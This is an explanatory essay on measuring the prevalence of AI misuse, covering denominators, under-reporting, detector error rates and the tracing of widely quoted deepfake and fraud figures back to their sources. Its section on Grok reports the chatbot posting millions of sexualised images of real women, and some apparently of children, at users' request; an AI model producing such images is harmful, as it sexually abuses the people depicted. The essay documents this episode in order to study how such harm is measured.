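# How Reliable Are Estimates of the Prevalence of AI Misuse?

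## What a prevalence figure has to state

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm someone or break the law. Examples include a fraudster cloning the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money, a pupil using an app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, and a criminal group having a chatbot write part of its malware. The term excludes accidents and malfunctions, even when they do as much damage. Estimates of how common misuse is have to draw on scattered sources: researchers' crawls of public websites, complaints logged by hotlines and platforms, numbers of banned accounts published by AI companies, detections counted by security firms, and polls that ask people what has happened to them.

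These sources have not yet produced a dependable overall picture. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that individual cases of AI-generated content being used for fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse are plentiful, but that systematic data on prevalence and severity "remains limited". They found that most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, which collect cases one at a time, and little comes from studies of whole populations. Victims and institutions hesitate to report cases because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. There is also little expert agreement on how common some of the offences are, including AI-enabled extortion, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in schools, and sabotage of people's reputations. The report covers research from before December 2025, but newer collections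 have the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures and attacks involving AI agents, states explicitly that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence.

### The five parts of a figure

A usable prevalence figure comes with a definition of misuse, the unit counted (person, image, message, account or incident), the denominator (the total the count is divided by), the period covered, and the method used to find cases.

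One of the better figures, for example, comes from a survey of over 16,000 people in 10 countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues. In it, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate imagery of them, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The act is generating the images, whether or not anyone shared them. The unit is a person, and the denominator is the respondents. The period reads as "ever" in Bengio and colleagues' account, so the figure can't be converted into new victims per year. The method is self-report, which misses people who don't know that such images of them exist.

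Of the five, the unit probably causes the most avoidable trouble, since whoever does the counting can simply state it. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a malware campaign one record regardless of how many people downloaded the malware. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, for deepfake investment scams. It found 13 entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, a rise of about 60%. Because a single entry can describe one victim or many, the range for people harmed was 13 to 1,101 in 2024 and 23 to 970,166 in 2025, which is too wide to establish a trend in victims.

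Denominators are harder, because often nobody has the right one. For those same scams, an analyst could divide by the roughly 249 million American adults who use the internet, but that number hardly changes from year to year and includes a great many people no scammer ever approached. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to use the number of scam approaches, successful or not, but could not estimate it because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. They labelled the trend in harm per approach "unclassifiable", and did the same for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. An AI company can use its own active users as the denominator, but *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares relying on such data to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. The comparison is about health research, but it also applies to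 misuse, because a person harmed by a fake image may never have opened the app that made it.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template for prevalence questions: among which subjects, exposed to what, how many harmful events occurred, and in what period? The template requires an analyst to state four of the five parts of a prevalence figure. They handle the fifth, how the cases came to light, by grading the evidence. The grades run from direct measurement down to abstention, which applies when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Abstaining is underrated, because a range from a thousand to a million shows how uncertain the evidence is, and a midpoint would hide that.

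### Prevalence, incidence, counts and shares

"How common AI misuse is" can refer to four kinds of number. A hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils shows how they differ. By the end of the spring term, classmates have made fake nudes of 20 pupils, 15 of them before the term began.

- Prevalence is the share of a defined population that is affected at or during a stated time. Here 20 pupils in 1,000, or 2%, have been targets at some point.
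- Incidence is the number of new cases in a stated period. Five pupils became targets this term, out of 985 who had not been targets before, which makes about 5 per 1,000 per term.
- A raw count has no denominator. The head teacher has three written complaints.
- A share of a selected set has a denominator, but one that the selection has already shaped. Two of the three complaints name the same app, so "67% of cases" involve it.

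A raw count can be useful on its own when the expected number of cases is zero. *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, gives the example of six students on one campus with meningococcal meningitis. No cases were expected, so the count was all that health officials needed to know. The first confirmed case of a new kind of attack is informative in the same way. Raw counts don't work for comparing places or years.

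Percentages of a selected set of cases are the figures most often mistaken for percentages of a wider population. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, of which about 4,400, or 6%, referred to AI. That figure doesn't measure the share of all investment frauds that involved AI, or the fraction of Americans who lost money to an AI-assisted one.

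Prevalence and incidence can also move in different directions, because prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by how long a case lasts. Suppose abusers post 1,000 new synthetic images a day and each stays online for 30 days. A crawl on any given day could find about 30,000. If platforms start removing images after three days, a crawl could find only about 3,000, even though abusers still post 1,000 new ones a day. Rates also need to be converted to the same period and base before they are compared. A rate of 25 per 1,000 a month is six times as high as one of 500 per 10,000 a year.

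### From the event to the statistic

Between an act of misuse and a number in a report lies a series of steps, and cases drop out at each. The misuse happens. Someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, and report it, and then an organisation has to count the report under the right heading. Reports that are mistaken enter along the way. As a formula:

reported count = true cases × P(noticed) × P(recognised as AI) × P(reported) × P(counted) + false positives

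Each probability applies to the cases that got through the step before.

Epidemiologists have used this reasoning on food poisoning for years. A person with *Salmonella* enters the US statistics only after seeing a doctor, giving a sample, and having a laboratory test it for the right organism. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated how many cases are lost at each step, partly by asking a sample of the public whether they had sought care when ill, and scaled up the laboratory counts accordingly. The multiplier was about 39 for *Salmonella*, 52.8 for *Campylobacter* and only 1.7 for invasive *Listeria*, an illness so severe that most patients seek care. Because the official counts are too low by such different factors, even ranking the diseases by confirmed cases would be misleading. The corrected numbers are also rough, even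 though the system is mature and has good data on most of its steps. The estimate for *Campylobacter* is 1.87 million foodborne illnesses a year, with a 90% interval from about 0.7 to 3.8 million.

Only partial evidence exists on how often victims of AI misuse recognise it and report it. Bengio and colleagues cite one experiment in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time, and another in which people mistook AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time. A victim fooled by a cloned voice may still find out later, when the relative it imitated calls. Mengesha and colleagues quote an estimate that 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. The surveys behind that estimate date from 2005 to 2017, before cloned voices were a consumer product.

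A count can rise while misuse stays flat. Suppose 100,000 people lose money to cloned-voice calls in a year. Of these, 90% notice that they were cheated, 20% of those realise that the voice was synthetic, 5% of those report it, and the agency files half of the reports under AI. That leaves 450 cases. Adding 150 ordinary scams that people wrongly reported as AI brings the published count to 600. If news coverage of voice cloning doubles recognition to 40% the next year, the count would be 900 plus 150, or 1,050. That is a 75% rise, even though the same number of people lost money. False positives can also jump, as they did when false reports from Amazon entered a hotline's figures.

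Mengesha and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if the biases stay the same from one year to the next, they cancel when the two years are compared, so the trend can be sound even when the level is too biased to use. That is correct, but it helps with AI misuse only if people recognize the misuse at a constant rate, which seems unlikely while synthetic media grow more convincing and the public grows more suspicious of them. Record-keeping also changes. The FBI's annual report on internet crime first had a dedicated section on AI in the edition for 2025.

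Researchers can check media-based counts against something close to the truth in one area, self-driving cars, though the data cover accidents rather than misuse. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision and the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those filings with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly numbers barely moved together (a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement), even after allowing for late news coverage. Misuse has no mandatory record of this kind, and offenders hide, so there is little reason to expect news-based counts to do better there. The counting can also depend on individual contributors. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a prolific contributor to the same database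 who would stop adding articles about an incident when they were no longer interesting or when time ran out.

### When a detector does the counting

Software does much of the counting by scanning images, messages or accounts and flagging the suspicious ones. Three quantities describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and unlike the other two, it depends heavily on how common the misuse is.

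Take a million items, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks the rules, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. There are 1,000 violating items, and the detector flags 900 of them. There are 999,000 innocent items, and it wrongly flags 1% of those, which is 9,990. Of the 10,890 flags, about 8% are right. Small changes to the assumptions move the result a long way:

| Violating items | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
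|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 90% | 99% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 99% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

When real cases are rare, a perfect catch rate hardly helps a detection system, while cutting false alarms tenfold helps enormously. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches for hackers, and identifies the false alarm rate as the limiting factor.

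Someone who reads the flag rate as the prevalence would estimate 1.1% when the true figure is 0.1%. They could also miss a doubling of misuse, from 1 to 2 in 1,000, because it raises the total number of flags by only 8%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Human review of the flags removes many of the false ones but doesn't find the 100 violating items that the detector missed. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them with a short formula. Reviewers and survey questions also have a sensitivity and a specificity, though people publish them less often.

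### AI use and AI's contribution

A count of "AI-enabled" cases does not show whether AI made a difference. A scammer who has a chatbot fix the grammar of an email could have sent it with the mistakes in, whereas a teenager with no editing skills needs the tool to produce a realistic nude of a classmate. Both cases count as AI use, but only the second clearly adds to the total harm. Showing that AI added harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

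The definition of AI misuse can determine a prevalence figure before anyone looks at data. In their cyberattack case, Mengesha and colleagues counted any use of AI in support of an attack as AI-enabled, and then had to assume that practically every sophisticated attack on the financial sector qualified. Under that assumption, the number of AI-enabled attacks is essentially the number of sophisticated attacks. The share of FBI investment-fraud complaints counted as involving AI also depends on the definition. About 6% of the 2025 complaints refer to AI, but about 85% fall under a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Neither figure measures the share of losses that AI caused.

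In their review of cyber threats, Bengio and colleagues separately list the observed trend, the confirmed uses of AI, and their own judgement of how much AI contributed. They think AI very likely contributed to the trends in phishing and deepfakes. For data and password theft, where one source recorded an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks, they think AI's role was limited and probably secondary to other causes, though some of the attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. They add that better detection could account for some of the recorded growth in attacks. These judgements rest on evidence from 2025 and earlier, so AI's contribution relative to other causes may have changed since.

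## Tracing a figure to its first count

Some of the most quoted figures on AI misuse began as guesses or forecasts rather than measurements, and the people who repeated them didn't say so. Before checking a figure's definition and denominator, an analyst should follow its citations back to an original count, or until the citations run out. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find the earliest statement of the figure. A search for the number together with its year or an unusual phrase often turns up older versions.
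2. Open the original document, including its footnotes and any note on method. A news report about the document is no substitute.
3. Note who counted what, where and when. If nobody counted, note who made the guess and what they based it on.
4. Compare the original wording with the retelling. The verb, the date, the unit and the scope are the parts that people most often change.

Several warning signs suggest that a figure won't trace back to a count: the phrase "experts estimate" without any named experts, a very round number, a forecast quoted in the past tense, or a link to a page that offers only another link. These signs don't prove that a figure is wrong. The often-repeated claim that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic does trace back to a count, although an old one. Academic sources can also be unreliable. The claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks came from a research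 paper that did not hold up under scrutiny.

### Europol's 90%

Deepfakes are images, video or audio made or altered with AI to look or sound real. In *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on their criminal uses, Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote that "experts estimate" as much as 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026. Europol defined synthetic media as anything generated or manipulated with AI, and added that most of it is made for games, to improve services or to improve quality of life, so the 90% figure would not measure misuse even if it were correct.

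Europol's footnote cites one source, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, a 2020 book by the author and consultant Nina Schick. Her biography on the website of the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*, gives the book's prediction as over 90% by 2030, so either that date or Europol's is probably wrong. In a podcast interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Schick said the number came from some experts she had been talking to, whom she did not name. They thought that up to 90% of *audiovisual* content online would be synthetic by the end of the decade. She called it a "punchy stat" and defended it as showing where things were heading. By January 2023, according to PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023), she was suggesting that AI might generate 90% of all online content by 2025.

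The figure traces back no further than that conversation. Schick advises Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, and its chief executive, Riparbelli, was making similar forecasts at about the same time. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (2025), he recalled predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025, and conceded that the present level is hard to measure. Whether he was one of Schick's experts is unknown, but people who build synthetic-media companies would probably expect synthetic media to become common.

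Meanwhile, the claim was being stated with more certainty. Harrison's *Experts*, an article for the technology site Futurism, quoted Europol's "may be" accurately, but under a headline that changed this to "will be". Truepic, another company that Schick advises, sells tools for authenticating media, and it published *Experts Now Suggest 90% of Digital Content Will be Synthetic by 2025* without giving a source. In *Sourcing Truth*, Klein (2024) described how he had taken the figure from Futurism for his own newsletter, after seeing that Futurism had taken it from Europol, which he thought was "not a shabby source". That was reasonable, and it shows why the second step of the procedure includes the footnotes.

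Measurements now exist for one kind of content. Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, took a random sample of 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 and ran them through AI detectors. It classed an article as AI-generated if the detectors attributed more than half of the text to AI. As UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, reports, Graphite put the AI-generated share at about 52%, with a peak in November 2024. A repeat in early 2026, with three detectors in place of two, gave 50%. Among articles that ranked in Google's search results the share was only 14%, so the answer depends heavily on whether the denominator is what people publish or what a search engine shows to readers. (UTS, incidentally, gives Europol's prediction as 92%.)

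The figure of 90% by 2026 was much too high for articles. Graphite's detectors make mistakes, and articles people write with AI are hard to classify, but errors large enough to account for a gap of 40 percentage points seem unlikely. Schick's experts were talking about video and images, which Graphite did not study, and their deadline of 2030 has not arrived. Europol's source supports the modest claim that around 2020, some unnamed experts expected most audiovisual content to be synthetic within ten years.

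The same Europol report does contain a real count. In December 2020 Sensity, an Amsterdam company that tracks deepfakes, found 85,047 deepfake videos on popular streaming websites, a number it described as doubling every six months. Far fewer people quote that figure, though it comes with details of who counted what, where and when.

### Eight million deepfakes

The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, a case study from February 2026, states without a source that around eight million deepfakes were shared in 2025, compared with half a million two years earlier. A government news release from two weeks before, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, says that eight million "are estimated to have been shared". An older government case study on work done in 2024, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, says that "a projected eight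 million will be shared in 2025". The figure therefore predates the deepfakes it describes, and it did not change after the year ended. None of the three documents describes a count or a method for the projection.

The press coverage does not trace the estimate to an original count. A computer scientist writing in Fortune (2025) credited it to DeepStrike, a cybersecurity firm. In *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, DeepStrike's Khalil (2025) says the firm had only repeated the estimate and that the source is the UK government. Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) attributes it to "government figures". In *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, Colman, chief executive of the detection company Reality Defender, described what was a projection as a "UK government study".

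The comparison's other figure, 500,000 for 2023, is easier to trace. In June of that year, The Star's *Elections colliding with AI boom* (2023) quoted an estimate from DeepMedia, a company that makes detection tools, that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes would be shared on social media worldwide in 2023. Half the year was still to come, so this was a forecast too. That November, DeepMedia presented slides titled *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023), stating that deepfakes and other AI-generated content were doubling every three to six months. The slide with the growth rate gives no data for it.

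If 500,000 doubles every six months, it reaches exactly 8 million after two years. The base figure, base year and growth rate all match, so the government's number is very probably DeepMedia's forecast extended at the slower of the company's two rates. This is an inference, because no government document names DeepMedia and other firms were also talking about six-month doublings. Whatever the figure's source, nobody has produced a count of eight million deepfakes.

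This kind of extrapolation is extremely sensitive to its inputs. If 500,000 deepfakes doubled every three months, the fast end of DeepMedia's range, there would be 128 million after eight doublings. At the Fortune article's rate of growth, "nearing 900%" a year, the total would multiply by almost ten each year and reach nearly 50 million in two years. As Khalil points out, the two published figures imply about fourfold growth a year, or 300%. Sensity's 85,047 videos, doubled every six months from December 2020, would have become 5.4 million by the end of 2023 and 87 million by the end of 2025. The Sensity and DeepMedia totals shouldn't match closely, because Sensity counted videos on certain websites at one moment, whereas DeepMedia was forecasting how much video and audio would be shared in a year. Still, the results range from 8 million to 128 million, and there is little reason to prefer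 any number in that range.

The true number could well be higher than eight million. DeepMedia's estimate covered video and voice, while the government's definition also includes still images, which are far quicker to make. Colman thought eight million was small compared with what his company sees, although he sells detection. Khalil cites a dataset, built from news reports, that links 3.46 million synthetic files to 821 attacks in the first half of 2026. A single high-volume tool accounts for much of that total. Tracing a figure shows how much evidence supports it but doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

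The original source shows that one vendor, in mid-2023, expected about half a million video and voice deepfakes to appear on social media worldwide that year. The estimate did not separate harmful deepfakes from jokes and advertisements, or British ones from the rest. The UK government has nonetheless used the later figure, which lacks a source, to explain why it is building a framework for testing detection tools, although the case for the framework doesn't depend on that figure.

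### Deloitte's $40 billion

The consultancy Deloitte labelled its figure a prediction from the start. Its Center for Financial Services forecast that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027. The forecast starts from losses of $12.3 billion in 2023 and uses a growth rate of 32% a year.

Those numbers are slightly inconsistent. Four years of 32% growth would multiply the base by about 3.04, giving $37.3 billion. Reaching $40 billion would take annual growth of a little over 34%. The difference is probably due to rounding, but it adds nearly $3 billion to the headline figure.

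Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center tracks for how much generative AI might worsen it. It then assigned each type an expected growth rate to 2027 under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of AI adoption by criminals. It drew on historical trends and the opinions of its own fraud specialists to make these choices. For fraud by compromised business email, it started from reported losses of about $2.7 billion in 2022 and projected $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario, which is growth of roughly 34% a year.

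So the FBI's data supply the starting point, and judgement supplies everything after it. The choice of scenario matters a great deal. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the $40 billion belongs to the aggressive scenario, which fits Deloitte's own phrase "as much as". CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, gives Deloitte's more conservative figure as $22 billion. That would need growth of only about 16% a year from the same base. Roughly $18 billion of the headline, in other words, comes from assuming that criminals adopt AI quickly. (AI CERTs also credits Deloitte with simulations that Deloitte's description of its method does not mention.)

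Readers most often misunderstand the base, which covers all fraud, with or without AI. Deloitte (2024) makes this clear in a later summary, which describes AI as driving US fraud losses up "from some $12 billion" to $40 billion. How much of the 2027 total is due to AI depends on how fast fraud would have grown without generative AI, and Deloitte published no forecast for that case. The rates in the first column here are hypothetical, and the last column uses the $37.3 billion that 32% growth produces.

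| Yearly growth without AI | Losses in 2027 without AI | Losses that AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.3 billion | $25.0 billion |
| 10% | $18.0 billion | $19.3 billion |
| 20% | $25.5 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 30% | $35.1 billion | $2.2 billion |

Even if fraud would have stopped growing without AI, AI would account for $25 billion, well below the headline figure. If fraud was already growing at nearly 30% a year, AI would add very little.

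Most retellings lose this distinction. Quartz kept it, reporting the $40 billion as total US banking losses from fraud. But DuckDuckGoose, which sells deepfake detection, wrote in *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime* that "deepfake-enabled financial crime" is growing 32% a year from $12.3 billion in 2023. This counts all the fraud in the 2023 figure as deepfake fraud and presents a forecast growth rate as a current one. The original supports the narrower claim that Deloitte's specialists thought total US fraud losses could roughly triple in four years if criminals adopted generative AI quickly.

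### When a forecast is useful

A bank deciding how many fraud investigators to hire for next year cannot wait for next year's count. Police forces and governments are in the same position, and Europol's report came out of workshops in which more than 80 law enforcement experts discussed trends up to 2030. Informed guesses are appropriate for that kind of exercise. Schick's 90% figure was wrong for 2026, but her defence of it has some merit, because AI went from writing few online articles to writing about half of those in Graphite's sample.

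People can also check a forecast that states its base and growth rate. Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year implies losses of $16.2 billion in 2024, $21.4 billion in 2025 and $28.3 billion in 2026, which readers can compare with reported losses for the same 26 types of fraud as they come out. A large gap would be a good reason to stop quoting the $40 billion figure, though a match would not show that AI caused the losses.

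This defence applies to using a forecast for planning, but not to using it as evidence of how much misuse is happening now, which is how people mostly use the eight million figure. An honest version of the figure would explain that DeepMedia forecast about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes for 2023, and that the number would reach eight million in 2025 if it doubled every six months. Readers could then see that the result depends on a vendor's guess and an assumed growth rate, and could try a different rate.

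## Crawls and samples of public content

The claim that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic comes from a crawl, which is a count of material on public web pages. Researchers choose the sites, software collects the posts or files on them, people or AI models label each item, and the researchers total the labels. If there are too many items to label, they label a sample and multiply the share with each label by the total number of items.

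The list of sites to crawl is the sampling frame, and the count covers only those sites. People who misuse AI tend to gather in particular places, so the choice of sites can determine the estimate. Collecting more pages from the same sites or labelling them better doesn't fix this.

### Deeptrace's 96%

Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. They worked for Deeptrace, the company that later became Sensity, and they collected the data in June and July 2019. They looked in three kinds of place:

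- **Dedicated deepfake pornography sites.** They typed "deepfake porn portal" and "deepfake porn website" into Google and followed links from deepfake forums. These sites held 13,254 videos.
- **The ten most popular mainstream pornography sites.** They searched each for the word "deepfake" and found 802 videos.
- **YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion.** Searching YouTube for "deepfake" returned many videos *about* deepfakes, so there they counted only the output of channels that mostly published deepfakes. By subtraction, this third group comes to 622 videos.

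The two pornographic groups add up to 14,056 videos, or 96% of the total. But two of the three searches were for pornography, and the third was narrow. It would have missed a face-swapped film scene on an ordinary YouTube channel or a faked politician on Facebook, and all the sources were in English. The count of 622 non-pornographic videos is therefore the less reliable one. Another 13,434 non-pornographic deepfakes anywhere on the internet would have reduced the pornographic share to half, and nobody knows whether that many existed in 2019.

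IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that Deeptrace had also found 96% in December 2018, when its total was only 7,964. The matching figure is weak confirmation, because searching the same kinds of places twice would tend to give the same share.

A later count has the same problem. Security Hero, a cybersecurity firm, reported 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, 98% of them pornographic. According to FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, Security Hero's method was similar to Deeptrace's. Three members of the Northern Ireland Assembly quoted one firm's percentage or the other's in a debate in January 2026, and FactCheckNI rated their claims as supported by evidence. The members quoted the reports correctly, but FactCheckNI did not test whether the places searched were representative of all deepfakes.

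Security Hero's total is 550% higher than Deeptrace's for 2019, an increase that two of the three members also quoted. But it is only 13% higher than the 85,047 videos Sensity counted in December 2020, about three years earlier. Sensity's rate of doubling every six months would have produced millions of videos in that time. Neither growth rate probably means much, because the lists of sites differ, and a single site can greatly affect a count. MrDeepFakes, then the largest open community for sexual deepfakes, alone held about 43,000 videos in November 2023, equal to 45% of Security Hero's total.

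The count supports the narrower claim that, in mid-2019, nearly all the deepfake videos that English-language searches could find on specialised sites and channels were pornographic, and the pornographic ones that Deeptrace analysed all showed women. The figure is a poor guide to 2026, when deepfakes appear well outside specialised channels. For example, Deeptrace's searches would have missed most of the fakes about the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, which clogged social media feeds in January, according to Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal*.

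A different starting point can produce a nearly opposite result. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined "bounties" on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, where users offer rewards for content they want. Of 321 requests for deepfakes, 289 targeted women, but only 24, or 7%, were categorized as not safe for work. That 7% doesn't describe deepfakes in general either, because it counts requests rather than videos, and a user who obtains a "safe" model of a real woman can still try to make nudes with it.

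*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, mostly on Civitai. They had been downloaded just under 15 million times in total. Anyone who downloads a model can make unlimited images with it, so neither figure can be converted into a count of images or victims.

### Crawls of a single site

Academic researchers have mostly avoided claims about the whole internet. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to describe one site completely. In October and November 2023, their software opened the site's numbered video pages in order until it reached one that did not exist. This yielded 42,986 videos posted by 1,880 users. The researchers compared the results with the live site and checked 10% samples by hand. They reported missing private activity, conversations on other platforms,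 and items that changed or disappeared during the crawl.

MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities as targets, so a sample of its content would be expected to show a low share of private individuals. Even so, Han and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,942 people they checked, or 14%, fell far below the site's thresholds for fame, which started at 100,000 followers on most platforms. They checked only the most frequently depicted half of the targets, and private individuals are probably more common in the other half.

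*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board with no such rule on the anonymous forum 4chan, where users post photographs and ask others to make sexual images of the people in them. From 27 January to 8 March 2026, the researchers collected 3,661 threads and identified 24,105 sexual AI images and videos. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with "only 4.7% in prior studies". The researchers conclude that abusers have shifted from public figures to people they know.

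The 4.7% appears to be a mistake. Han and colleagues found that 95.3% of the targets on MrDeepFakes were women, so 4.7% is the share who were not. Their figure for people below the site's fame thresholds is 14%, but the site barred such people, and the figure counts individuals, whereas Cui and colleagues counted files. The definitions of a celebrity also differ. Cui and colleagues included influencers with more than 10,000 followers, so someone with 50,000 would be a celebrity in their study but not on MrDeepFakes. A shift toward non-celebrities over time is plausible, since a single photograph is now enough to make a fake, but comparing these two sites can't establish it. The evidence about the 4chan board itself is stronger. Of 16,876 requests there, about three-quarters concerned non-celebrities.

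The labels in the 4chan study vary in quality. Cui and colleagues checked 200 videos by hand and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 videos, which seems fair. Their celebrity labels agreed with human judgement on 88 of 100 test images, so the 55.8% could be off by several points. They also treated every sexual image that a detector classed as AI-made as an image of a real person, so an invented woman would count as a non-celebrity victim.

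A complete crawl has no sampling error, but its count can still depend on a few people. One 4chan user made 780 of the items, about 3% of the total, and 61 users with regular names made a fifth. The count for the next 41 days could change noticeably if some of them stopped posting for a while.

### Grok's images on X

At the end of December 2025, people on the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs others had posted. Grok replies from a public account on X, so outsiders could collect the images. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. On 8 January X restricted image generation to paying users.

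Several teams estimated how much of this output was sexual, which makes the episode an unusually good test of the method. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images, and The Decoder reported its results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues did their own analysis for The New York Times. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026) analysed another 20,000 images for the research group AI Forensics. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes and social media, counted images for 24 hours, and The Star published Bloomberg's account of the results in *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, watched the public photo tab of Grok's account, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized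 images of real women on X*. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin gathered about 500 posts, probably the "almost 500 cases" that Indicator mentions.

| Team | Period | Frame | Sample | What counts | Labelling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Grok's images on X, 4.6 million | 20,000, random | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, underwear, swimwear or similar; sexual fluids | AI model; people checked all images of children | 12,995 sexualised (65%), scaled to 3.0 million; 101 likely children, scaled to 23,338 |
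| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec–8 Jan | Grok's images on X, 4.4 million | 525,000, from 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | Two AI models; people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Grok's images on X | About 20,000, not exhaustive | People in minimal attire; apparent age, in any clothing | AI model; 100 images checked by hand | 53% in minimal attire; 2% appear 18 or younger |
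| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 Jan | Grok's images on X | One day's images | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | Not described | 6,700 an hour; 85% of images sexualised |
| Copyleaks | 31 Dec | Grok's photo tab | Images seen during the review | Non-consensual sexualised images | Company's own review | About one a minute |
| Trinity College Dublin | Around New Year | Posts on X | About 500 posts | Individual cases | – | No rate |

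The estimates work out to about 11,400 sexualised images an hour for the CCDH, 8,300 for Conger and colleagues (women only), 6,700 for Oh and 60 for Copyleaks. The last figure is so low because Copyleaks counted only images that it judged non-consensual and watched only one tab, on the first day of the surge. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it is best read as a minimum.

Oh's two numbers are hard to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the output, Grok was posting about 7,900 an hour, but the total of 4.4 million works out at an average of about 20,000. Oh's collection may have missed more than half of the images, Grok may have posted fewer than usual that day, or the 85% may come from a different set. Indicator mistakenly gave the 6,700 as the total for 24 hours, which is too low by a factor of 24. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized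 deepfakes per hour from Grok* put Grok at almost 100 times the output of five other deepfake sites combined. Bloomberg had written that those sites "averaged 79" images an hour. Grok's output was about 85 times theirs if 79 is the combined figure, but only 17 times if it is the average for each site.

The Trinity College Dublin collection has no denominator, so it provides examples rather than a rate. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, reports percentages, but only for a selected set of 1,625 requests for abusive images. Of these requests, 72% related to women, and 98% of those were sexualised. Neither percentage measures how often people used Grok abusively.

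### How much is sampling error

A sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images can be unrepresentative by chance. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* items, it is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the CCDH's 65%, the standard error is 0.0034, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 64.3% to 65.6% for the share of sexualised images, and 2.97 to 3.03 million for their total number.

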